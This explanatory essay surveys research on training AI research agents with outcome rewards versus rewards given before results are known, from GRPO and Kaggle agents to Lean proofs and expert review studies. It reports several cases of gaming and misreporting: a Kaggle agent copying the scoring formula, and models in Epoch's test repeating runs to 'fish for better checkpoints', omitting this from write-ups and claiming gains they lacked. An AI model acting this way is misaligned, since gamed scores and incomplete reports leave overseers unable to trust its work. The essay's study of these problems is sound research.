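The search tested 500 or 800 ideas per model, while the two reinforcement learning runs tested roughly 10,000 and 8,700. The models that searched were much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so this does not prove that search is the better method. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5 had the same number of attempts with and without the search. It did clearly better with the search on the pretraining task, so it was able to use the scores to improve its ideas.

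### Why the reward failed

A likely reason Qwen's best ideas failed to improve is that GRPO trains a model to raise its average reward, which it can do by repeating a safe idea. The executor made this worse by failing on complex ideas, so the reward depended on how easy an idea was to program as well as how good it was. Delayed or rare rewards don't explain the failure, because testing a pretraining idea took about 25 minutes of computing and even a small gain raised the reward.

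It is unclear which cause mattered more. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave language models a summary of the experiment and asked what to do next. Like the original authors, GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the executor. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change how the model learns, because over 90% of ideas already ran. But that figure comes from Claude models that programmed their own pretraining ideas. Qwen's low average rewards suggest that many more of its ideas crashed, so a better executor would probably have helped, though it would not have removed the incentive to repeat whatever scores best on average.

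The experiment therefore supports the conclusion of the reply to the critics better than its reasoning. A developer who gave up this outcome reward would have lost little, since the model got no better at finding exceptional ideas. But according to the reply, the problem is the nature of research outcomes, whereas much of the problem here came from the training objective and the executor, which developers can change. Training on a results-blind reward with GRPO would also raise the average reward, and could teach a model to repeat a few safe proposals that score well with the judge. The evidence is limited to one trained model and two tasks.

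### Learning to win Kaggle competitions

Outcome rewards have worked better for engineering. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. The agent writes a program that learns from the competition's data, and the reward is the program's score on held-out data. They trained a separate copy of the agent for each task, usually for one to three days on eight GPUs.

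Standard training made the agent favour fast programs. To avoid leaving GPUs idle, the system updated the agent as results came in instead of waiting for slow programs to finish. In an hour, a one-minute program can return 60 results and a half-hour program only two. Even if the agent is equally likely to write either, the fast program contributes 30 times as much to the updates. On one text-classification task, the agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65.

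Yang and colleagues multiplied each update by the program's running time, which cancels the advantage of speed. The agent then discovered slower and better methods, though its programs still tended to get faster during training. A developer who trained one agent on both quick and slow research would face the same bias on a much larger scale. If some results take an hour and others a month, the agent will learn mostly from the quick ones.

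The agent also needed partial credit, because a program that crashed while saving its answers scored no higher than one that couldn't load the data. Yang and colleagues had a separate, frozen copy of the model insert lines of code that print a message, such as "loaded data", as the program completes each step. A program that fails completely gets −10. One that fails partway gets an extra 0.1 for each message it prints, up to seven messages. A program that works gets its actual score, generally between −1 and 1.

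If the agent inserted the lines that print these messages itself, it could learn to print them without doing the work. The reward scale is also a safeguard, because a broken program that prints all seven messages still gets only −9.3. Score-only rewards also caused problems. On a task about finding the words that convey a tweet's sentiment, an agent learned to skip machine learning and pick words with a copy of the scoring formula.

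With these changes, the trained agent beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model from 2024, on eight of the 12 tasks and lost on three. Claude produced no valid entry for the remaining task. The average improvement was 22%. Claude had software that helped it search for solutions, but no further training.

The comparison favours the trained agent in two ways. Yang and colleagues chose tasks where the small model could already produce a valid entry, and they used the same score as the reward and the final measure. Still, on all 12 tasks, the trained agent's best attempts beat those of untrained Qwen2.5-3B, which had the same search software as Claude. So outcome rewards can improve the best attempt as well as the average, at least when the agent has a lot to learn about writing working programs and choosing suitable settings.

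A follow-up, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026), also rewards speed. It subtracts a time penalty from each reward, equal to the running time multiplied by an estimate of the reward per second that the best earlier attempts achieved. A program that crashes immediately would then look attractive because it uses almost no time, so the method gives every failure a penalty of 10 plus the time penalty for the full time limit.

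With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on Kaggle tasks within the same time budget, by an average of 19.2% after excluding the best and worst of 22 results. Tian and Yang also tested it on the nanoGPT speedrun, where the trained model proposed changes and a stronger model wrote the code. The loss ended 85.7% further below the 3.28 target than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This nearly repeats the pretraining experiment of Si and colleagues with a newer model. But Tian and Yang did not measure how varied the ideas were, so their results don't show whether the ideas still collapse into a few simple ones.

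### Rewarding the best attempt

If averaging is the problem, a developer can change what the training maximises. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this, TTT-Discover. It trains a model on a single open problem to find one outstanding solution, so most attempts can be bad.

For attempts from a given starting point, *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes the objective as

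*J* = (1/β) × log E[exp(β*R*)]

*R* is the reward, E means the average over attempts, and β sets how much the best attempts count. When β is close to 0, *J* is the ordinary average. As β grows, *J* approaches the highest reward any attempt can reach.

Suppose a safe idea always gets a reward of 0.5, while a bold one gets 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The bold idea averages 0.09, so ordinary training would favour the safe one. With β = 10, *J* is 0.50 for the safe idea and 0.67 for the bold one, so training to maximise *J* would favour the bold idea.

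TTT-Discover adjusts β during training because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are small. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, giving priority to those that have led to the best results but also trying some that it has seldom used.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this training with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, making 25,600 attempts per problem for about $500. The model lowered the best known upper bound on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also beat the best human entry in a contest to speed up a calculation used in AlphaFold. It set no record on some other problems, including a second programming contest.

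The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered in the AlphaFold contest, where the best human-written program took 1,371 microseconds.

| What training maximises | Starts from earlier solutions | Fastest program found (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best attempt, with β adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |
| Best attempt, with β fixed | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
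| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Best attempt, with β adjusted | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Training on the average reward was barely better than no training, which fits what Si and colleagues found. Training for the best attempt helped a lot, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. Si and colleagues did neither in their main run. As a remedy, they tried showing the model earlier ideas, which is similar to letting it build on earlier solutions, but they still trained on the average reward. The results in the table cover only one problem, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

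Plain GRPO can reduce performance when it trains on a single problem for too long. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), performance on programming tasks peaked after one or two updates and then fell. Lower learning rates didn't prevent the decline. The study used only 320 attempts, so it doesn't show what a longer run with a different objective would do.

TTT-Discover is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce exceptional results, but weaker evidence that they can train a better researcher. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the solution and have no further use for the trained model, so they don't need it to do well on other problems. Critics of results-blind reward, however, worry about losing a more general ability to find good ideas. TTT-Discover also needs graded rewards, and its developers leave pass/fail problems to future work.

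Rewarding the best attempt is also risky when results are noisy, because the best result may just be the luckiest. The model mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 4.8 points in its AIME'24 score. If an agent tried 512 useless changes and tested each once, the best would typically score about 15 points above the average. TTT-Discover mostly avoids this problem because a computer can check a mathematical bound exactly and time a program fairly reliably. For noisier research, a developer would have to repeat the most promising experiments before rewarding them.

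### Keeping ideas varied

Another approach is to keep the average but stop one kind of idea from taking over. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose improvements to nanoGPT and to a recommender system at Alibaba. The reward came from a verifier, a model that predicts how well an idea will work. On nanoGPT, training with GRPO increased the most common family of methods from 42% to 62% of ideas.

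Much of this change was not visible in the wording. In a closer analysis, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8% during training, while those for methods changed by 18–29%. This may explain why a penalty for shared words had so little effect in Si and colleagues' work.

More accurate rewards made the narrowing worse. As the verifier's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 83%, the most common family's share of ideas rose from 49% to 63%. Replicating results to remove false positives would therefore not stop the narrowing, and might speed it up by showing more clearly which method earns the highest average reward.

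Zou and colleagues largely prevented it by lowering the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, except for the best idea in each family. This reduced the most common family's share on nanoGPT to 34%, below its level before reinforcement learning. The benefit was smaller in real experiments at Alibaba, where at least one of the model's top three ideas worked 83% of the time with the correction and 79% without it. The correction also means that the reward no longer depends only on outcomes, since two ideas with equal results can receive different rewards.

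Ideas can become less varied even when the model's weights don't change. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit training code or prompts and keep the edits that raise a score. Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50–70%, although the code changes looked as varied as ever. The decline was 69% smaller when the team steered the agent towards neglected kinds of edit, rejected near-repeats and undid changes whose gains didn't carry over to a separate test. Neither this team nor Zou and colleagues tried their remedies in Si and colleagues' original experiment, so it is unknown whether more varied ideas would have improved Qwen3-30B's best idea.

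## Are quick, checkable results a way round the problem?

Critics of results-blind reward can argue that developers needn't wait for final outcomes, because proxy outcomes such as benchmark scores arrive in minutes or hours. This is the strongest objection to the claim that outcome rewards teach little, and in some fields it is clearly right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case. A person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program then checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. The check is quick compared with finding a proof, and repeating it gives the same answer.

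In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, bad ideas passed the test 5% of the time, and they received more than a third of the rewards as a result. By contrast, invalid proofs almost never pass Lean's check. If none do, every rewarded proof is correct, even when only one attempt in a million succeeds. Selective reporting doesn't help an agent either, since submitting a hundred invalid proofs earns no more than submitting one.

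AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, showed that a model can learn from quick, checkable results. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on millions of problems written in Lean, rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

Proof checking removes the delay and nearly all the noise, but successes are still rare. If every attempt at a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that problem. During the Olympiad, AlphaProof dealt with this by training on variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals, which took up to three days. Mathematicians and models can produce easier versions of a problem almost without limit, but an easier version of a clinical trial still needs patients.

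By late 2026, AI was solving problems far harder than those in school contests. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

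How Anthropic trained Claude for this is much less clear. Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end describes the collaboration, not the training. AI companies commonly train models on mathematics with checkable answers, so such rewards probably contributed. Better pretraining may have helped too, and the public accounts don't show how much each mattered. But Claude could not have learned anything from a pass/fail reward for proving the Riemann hypothesis until an attempt succeeded. It must have learned what it needed from other tasks, or from smaller steps that Lean could check separately, and this was enough for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

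Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as someone wrote it. If a careless translation of a question into Lean includes two assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and an agent can earn the reward with a valid proof that doesn't answer the original question. Many experts can inspect the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it is short and famous, but a developer who trains on millions of machine-translated problems can't inspect them all.

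### Searching for better algorithms

Computers can also score many algorithms quickly. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, starts with a program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each version of the first. Language models propose changes to earlier versions, the evaluator scores the new ones, and AlphaEvolve keeps a varied set of good versions to build on next.

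One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, followed from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can confirm the new method by working through its formulas. The score is the number of multiplications, which is the quantity the researchers wanted to reduce rather than a proxy for it.

Another result did depend on a proxy. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the evaluator tested each rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads. When Google adopted the best rule, measurements in the data centres matched the simulator's results, and the rule now recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The proxy worked because the simulator closely resembled the data centres, and Google could soon check the resemblance.

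AlphaEvolve, like the evolutionary search by Si and colleagues, leaves the parameters of its language models unchanged. It shows that quick scores can guide a search to good solutions, but not that training on those scores produces a better researcher. A developer who trains an agent with a results-blind reward can still let it search this way. The agent would use every score to choose the next candidate, but its reward would not rise when the search succeeded.

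### Faster progress at AI companies

Building a better language model takes experiments, but AI companies have plenty of quick measurements to guide that work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside study of its current pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The nonprofit estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

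The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

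Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, criticised the study's lack of rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

If the acceleration is real, AI can speed up research that has quick measurements to guide it. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings, in which Anthropic's staff say that AI mostly assists human researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So people still do much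 of the work of deciding which measurements to trust and which gains to pursue. Outcome rewards should work best on tasks that are easy to verify, but METR warns that its index covers those tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the increase may be because researchers changed which tasks they handed over. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

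People have also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. Others complained that agents still lack research taste.

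### Asking agents for a new training method

These figures come from agents that work alongside researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do a whole project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO or had internet access.

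GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that and excluding improvements from other sources. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that luck could lift the score. The transcripts show both models understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

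Newer models probably knew SDPO from their training data, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning its source, but it still scored lower than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several discouraging experiments. The task was therefore hard even for models that had a good idea to work from.

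The test covers a single innovation, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. It has a clear score and a strong baseline, so a developer could easily turn it into an outcome reward. Unless the developer caught the repeated runs, that reward would have reinforced them.

### Research without a ready-made score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that no single number could settle, one from each of two unpublished papers, and asked them to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

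The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, argued that no approach of that kind could work, and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use left.

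Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But a second run of the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

The agents mainly struggled to judge when to give up on an idea and when a small experiment was too weak to rule one out. A developer could try to train that judgement by rewarding paper acceptance, but each attempt takes six days. Ten consecutive rounds of training would take two months, and 200 would take more than three years. A group of 16 attempts would cost up to $48,000 in model use alone, and experts would need days to review each paper.

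GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in the two studies. In Epoch's test, it repeated runs to raise its score and didn't report the repeats. For Kirgis and colleagues, it wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The Opus agents similarly dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence didn't support them. This fits the idea that having a score to beat encourages agents to select favourable results. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody trained the models on the results of either study, so the contrast is only suggestive.

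Agents do much better when someone has already defined the measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the project's human baseline on the nanoGPT speedrun. The search by Si and colleagues had fallen far short of the best human entry in the same contest. In safety research, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

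That is a success for quick, checkable results, and the agents found methods as well as writing code. But people had identified each failure and worked out how to measure it before the agents started. A score for deception is also a proxy, since a method could lower it while leaving the model deceptive in situations the test doesn't cover. And a method that works on small models may not work on the much larger ones most people use.

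### When a small-scale gain disappears

An agent can keep raising its score on a proxy while its work becomes less useful. Suppose a company wants ideas that help a large language model, but rewards an agent for lowering the error of a small one. The agent could keep earning reward with ideas that help the small model but not the large one.

| Kind of idea | Drop in error, small model | Drop in error, large model |
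|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the small model | 0.03 | 0 |
| Works at any size | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At first the agent proposes both kinds equally often, so its average idea lowers the error by 0.020 on the small model and by 0.005 on the large one. Training favours the ideas that get more reward. By the time 90% of the agent's ideas are of the first kind, the average reduction on the small model, which sets the reward, has risen by 40% to 0.028. The average reduction on the large model, which is what the company values, has fallen by 80% to 0.001.

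The agent achieved its gains on the small model without cheating, and an independent team that repeated the experiments would confirm them. Replication guards against luck and selective reporting, but repeating an experiment at one model size can't show whether the result applies at another.

Real training methods show a milder version of this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters at each step of training. For models with 100 million parameters, the best optimizers trained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. The paper also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so an agent that saves money by stopping its experiments early may choose the worse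 one.

Some small-scale gains have even less chance of carrying over. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents repeatedly edit a small model's training code and keep the changes that helped. Most of these changes adjusted existing settings, and some changed the random seed. A better seed lowers the error of that one run, but a researcher learns nothing from it about the next.

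A developer can reward an idea only if its gains hold up in larger models, but checking this takes much more computing. Developers usually increase training data roughly in proportion to model size, so a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computing to train. The same computing could test about 100 ideas at the smaller size. The developer could instead test several small sizes and extrapolate, or check only the most promising ideas on a large model. Either way, making the proxy more faithful brings back some of the expense and rarity of final outcomes.

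Extrapolation works least well for methods that bring gains only at large scale. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress may depend on such methods, so AI research could slow if companies stopped increasing the size of their training runs. He leaves this open, but notes that METR found no clear bottleneck, which is evidence against it.

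### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Patel argued in an earlier essay that training on checkable results is badly suited to producing conceptual breakthroughs. He now thinks AI research can advance very far without many of them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

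Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved a problem like Navier–Stokes without that ability.

Patel grants that AI progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that rely most on verification, such as finding counterexamples, but he may be conceding too much. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a count by the LessWrong writer djbinder, found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on 300 prominent open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. People had already posed all these problems, though, so the count doesn't bear on Ord's point about asking new questions.

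Patel then argues that solving well-defined problems matters more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable for the theory it leads to. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its central component, attention, already existed, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent agent that combined known ideas and tested every combination might have found it.

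Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says this skips the hard part, which is finding a measure that agents can't game. Patel replies that pretraining already has one, the model's error on text it hasn't seen. He suggests others, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Error on unseen text is very close to what developers want from pretraining, but an agent would measure it mostly on small models, whose error is only a proxy for a large model's.

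Patel gives a better answer in the same discussion. Advances in learning algorithms tend to be general, so they improve results on many different measures. For example, researchers built the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. A developer could therefore reward only ideas that improve results on several unrelated tests, which would make it harder for an agent to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

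Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks a program can grade select for clear-cut tasks, so progress on them makes AI look better at messy, real research than it is. The difference between Epoch's and Kirgis' results and the successes on well-defined measures supports this, though both studies used models that companies have since replaced.

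Whether quick, checkable results get round the problem depends largely on how much of AI research consists of improvements that a quick test can confirm. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier model development relies on open-ended research. If it relies on very little, a company that ignored results in training would give up a valuable signal in the field where it most wants automated researchers.

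There would also be a strong reason to worry about using quick, checkable results as a reward. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, agrees with Patel that AI will probably soon start automating AI research, as it has mathematics. But he argues that current training already produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

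## How good is a reward given before the results are known?

Outcome rewards are weak, but that justifies ignoring results only if an agent learns about as much from a reward given before the results are known. A judge who can't see the results has to check whether the agent did the work properly and decide whether the idea was worth testing. Checking the work is feasible with the logs and code, although the language model that Luo and colleagues used for this still made many mistakes. Critics worry mostly about the ideas, since an agent that runs flawless experiments on hopeless ideas discovers nothing.

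### Experts' opinions before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert opinions of ideas for language model research before and after the ideas were tried. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored all the ideas from their written descriptions.

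The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, within the topics that person had chosen. Participants could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

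| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas, written by Claude, scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure after them, though with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that result is much less likely to be due to chance. A developer who had used the first scores as a reward would have taught an agent to write more ideas like Claude's, which turned out no better than the human ones and possibly worse.

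Reviewers expected human ideas to have an average effectiveness of 4.8, and later reviewers also gave them 4.8. But the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas by nearly two points, perhaps because a language model can make a weak idea sound convincing in a way they had seldom seen in human proposals. This is a problem for results-blind reward, because a research agent in training produces only AI ideas.

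The scores also ranked individual ideas poorly. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the experiment. For AI ideas' excitement scores, the correlation was moderately negative.

Some of this weakness comes from noise in the reviews. Cortes and Lawrence found that about half the variation in NeurIPS review scores was specific to the reviewer. With that much noise, scores from two reviewers who agreed perfectly about papers' underlying quality would still have a correlation of only about 0.5. Averaging several reviewers, as this study did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The later scores are also opinions about a short project, so they are closer to a proxy than to a final outcome. Still, the reviewers of the finished projects had seen the experimental results and noticed weaknesses that the earlier reviewers had missed.

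### Do experts agree about proposals?

Even if experts can't predict results well, they might agree on which proposals are better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety research, then tested whether language models could predict the experts' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

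Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the cases where the researcher reported strong confidence.

The discussions showed why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could eventually settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and no experiment would settle a disagreement about how much a question matters.

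For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that experienced researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, with an uncertainty of about ten points either way. The other models scored between about 41% and the mid-50s, which is within the range of chance for a test this small.

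The 77% overstates how well human judges do, because it covers only the clearest comparisons. It also measures agreement with another expert, since nobody carried out the proposed projects. The experts could therefore all be wrong about the same proposal, as the reviewers of Claude's ideas seem to have been.

The models made some mistakes that have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer can correct for faults like these after finding them.

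The test may underestimate both people and models. The schedule allowed researchers about six minutes per proposal, plus four for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's score of only 48% when it did little reasoning gives the objection some support.

However, the scores don't show that models are getting better at judging proposals as quickly as they are at proving theorems. Baig and colleagues tested models released over most of a year, and only Fable 5 scored above the range expected by chance, by a narrow margin.

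### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Models look much better in a test of experimental design. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models direct experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. The model saw the results of each experiment before it chose the next. Sherburn measured how much compute the model needed to match the best human expert's score on the task. The expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's runs each cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert's.

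On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate has not increased recently.

Choosing the next experiment requires some foresight, so this is evidence that models have useful research judgement. But the task is easier than scoring a proposal without seeing any results, because a model that picks a poor experiment learns from the result and can try something else.

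*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar result in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A model might therefore be fairly good at judging whether a study can answer its question, but much worse at judging whether the question is worth answering.

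### Rewarding plans that nobody carries out

A judge can be useful in training without being very accurate, as long as its scores favour better work on average. Goel, Hazra and colleagues relied on this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where they trained a model to write research plans without running any of them. The model was a version of Qwen3-30B, and Si, Yang and colleagues later trained a model from the same family on the measured success of its ideas.

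The problems came from published papers. For each paper, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced and listed features that any good plan should have. Another model cut this list to ten, which became the rubric. The machine-learning part of the training data contained 6,872 such problems. In one problem from the separate test set, the agent had to design a system that improves the instructions language models read before using software tools. Among other things, the rubric required the system to try tools out in varied ways and to decide when to stop revising the instructions.

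The grader was a copy of the original model that stayed unchanged throughout training. It saw the rubric, but the model being trained did not. Seeing the rubric is supposed to make grading a plan easier than writing one. For each of the rubric's ten items, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines. The guidelines covered vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification, unnecessary cost, ethical problems, inconsistency with the rest of the plan and failure to meet every part of the item. An item counted only if the grader found no violations, and the reward was based on the share of items that counted.

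This reward avoids some of the problems of pass/fail outcomes. It arrives moments after the model finishes a plan. Ten items allow 11 possible scores, so a score can carry up to about 3.5 bits of information (log₂ 11), while a pass or fail carries at most 1 bit. Plans in a group will also seldom all get the same score. But the score reflects the grader's opinion, so this information is useful only to the extent that the opinion tracks the quality of the plan.

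In early experiments, the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to mention something that satisfies each item, and language models also tend to prefer long answers. Goel and colleagues therefore let the model reason at any length but penalised it if the final plan exceeded a strict length limit. They caught this problem because length is easy to see. It would be harder to notice if the model habitually proposed fashionable methods or sounded more certain than the evidence allows.

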